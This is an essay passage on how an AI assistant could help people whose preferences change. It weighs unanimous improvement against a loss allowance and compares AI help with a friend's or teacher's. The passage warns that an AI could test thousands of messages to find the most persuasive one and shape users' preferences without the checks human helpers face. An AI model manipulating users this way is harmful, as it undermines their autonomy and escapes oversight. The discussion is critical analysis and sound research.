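Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI may not need an optimal answer. People usually help one another in acceptable ways without an agreed theory of which self to serve. A friend might invite Diana for a walk, accept it if she says no, and ask again at the weekend. We could call this good help without showing that it maximises anything.

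Aiming for acceptable behaviour also leaves more options open than unanimous improvement does. Instead of letting every self veto any loss, we could tolerate losses up to some allowance $\delta$:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) - \delta \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Tired Diana loses 110 points from each nudge. An allowance of 110 would let the trainer nudge her once in ten steps, whereas unanimous improvement would never allow it. A small allowance would also keep one possible self's trivial objection from blocking help that every other self wants.

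But the same allowance would let a feed show natural Bob one conspiracy video. The formula allows compromise but doesn't supply the judgement that a good friend uses, so if we want to permit the nudge and forbid the video, we must set different allowances for exercise and conspiracy theories. The selves could also exaggerate their losses to block a policy they dislike.

An AI could handle many ordinary cases well without a complete written rule. People learn to judge such cases from examples, criticism and experience, and an AI might learn in a similar way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar proposal, which is to train assistants on human judgements about good assistance. The AI could still fail in unfamiliar cases, where people's judgements may be divided or missing.

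The comparison with friends is weaker when it comes to influence. A friend who pushes Derek into poetry has to live with his resentment and may lose him. Derek probably has other friends who will tell him to stop. No friend talks to millions of people or tests thousands of messages to find the most persuasive one. People also manipulate one another, so societies restrict advertising and punish fraud instead of relying on good judgement alone.

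Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that the difficulties they describe arise even for a designer who cares only about users' welfare, while real companies have incentives that often conflict with it. A company can sincerely train its assistant to behave like a good friend and still keep whichever version users return to most often.

Human helpers show that someone can assist people usefully without a complete theory of changing preferences. A good teacher changes pupils in ways they couldn't have chosen in advance, and most people find that acceptable. But parents can complain, other teachers see the results, and the pupil eventually leaves the class. An AI tutor trained on examples of good teaching would have none of these checks unless someone added them.
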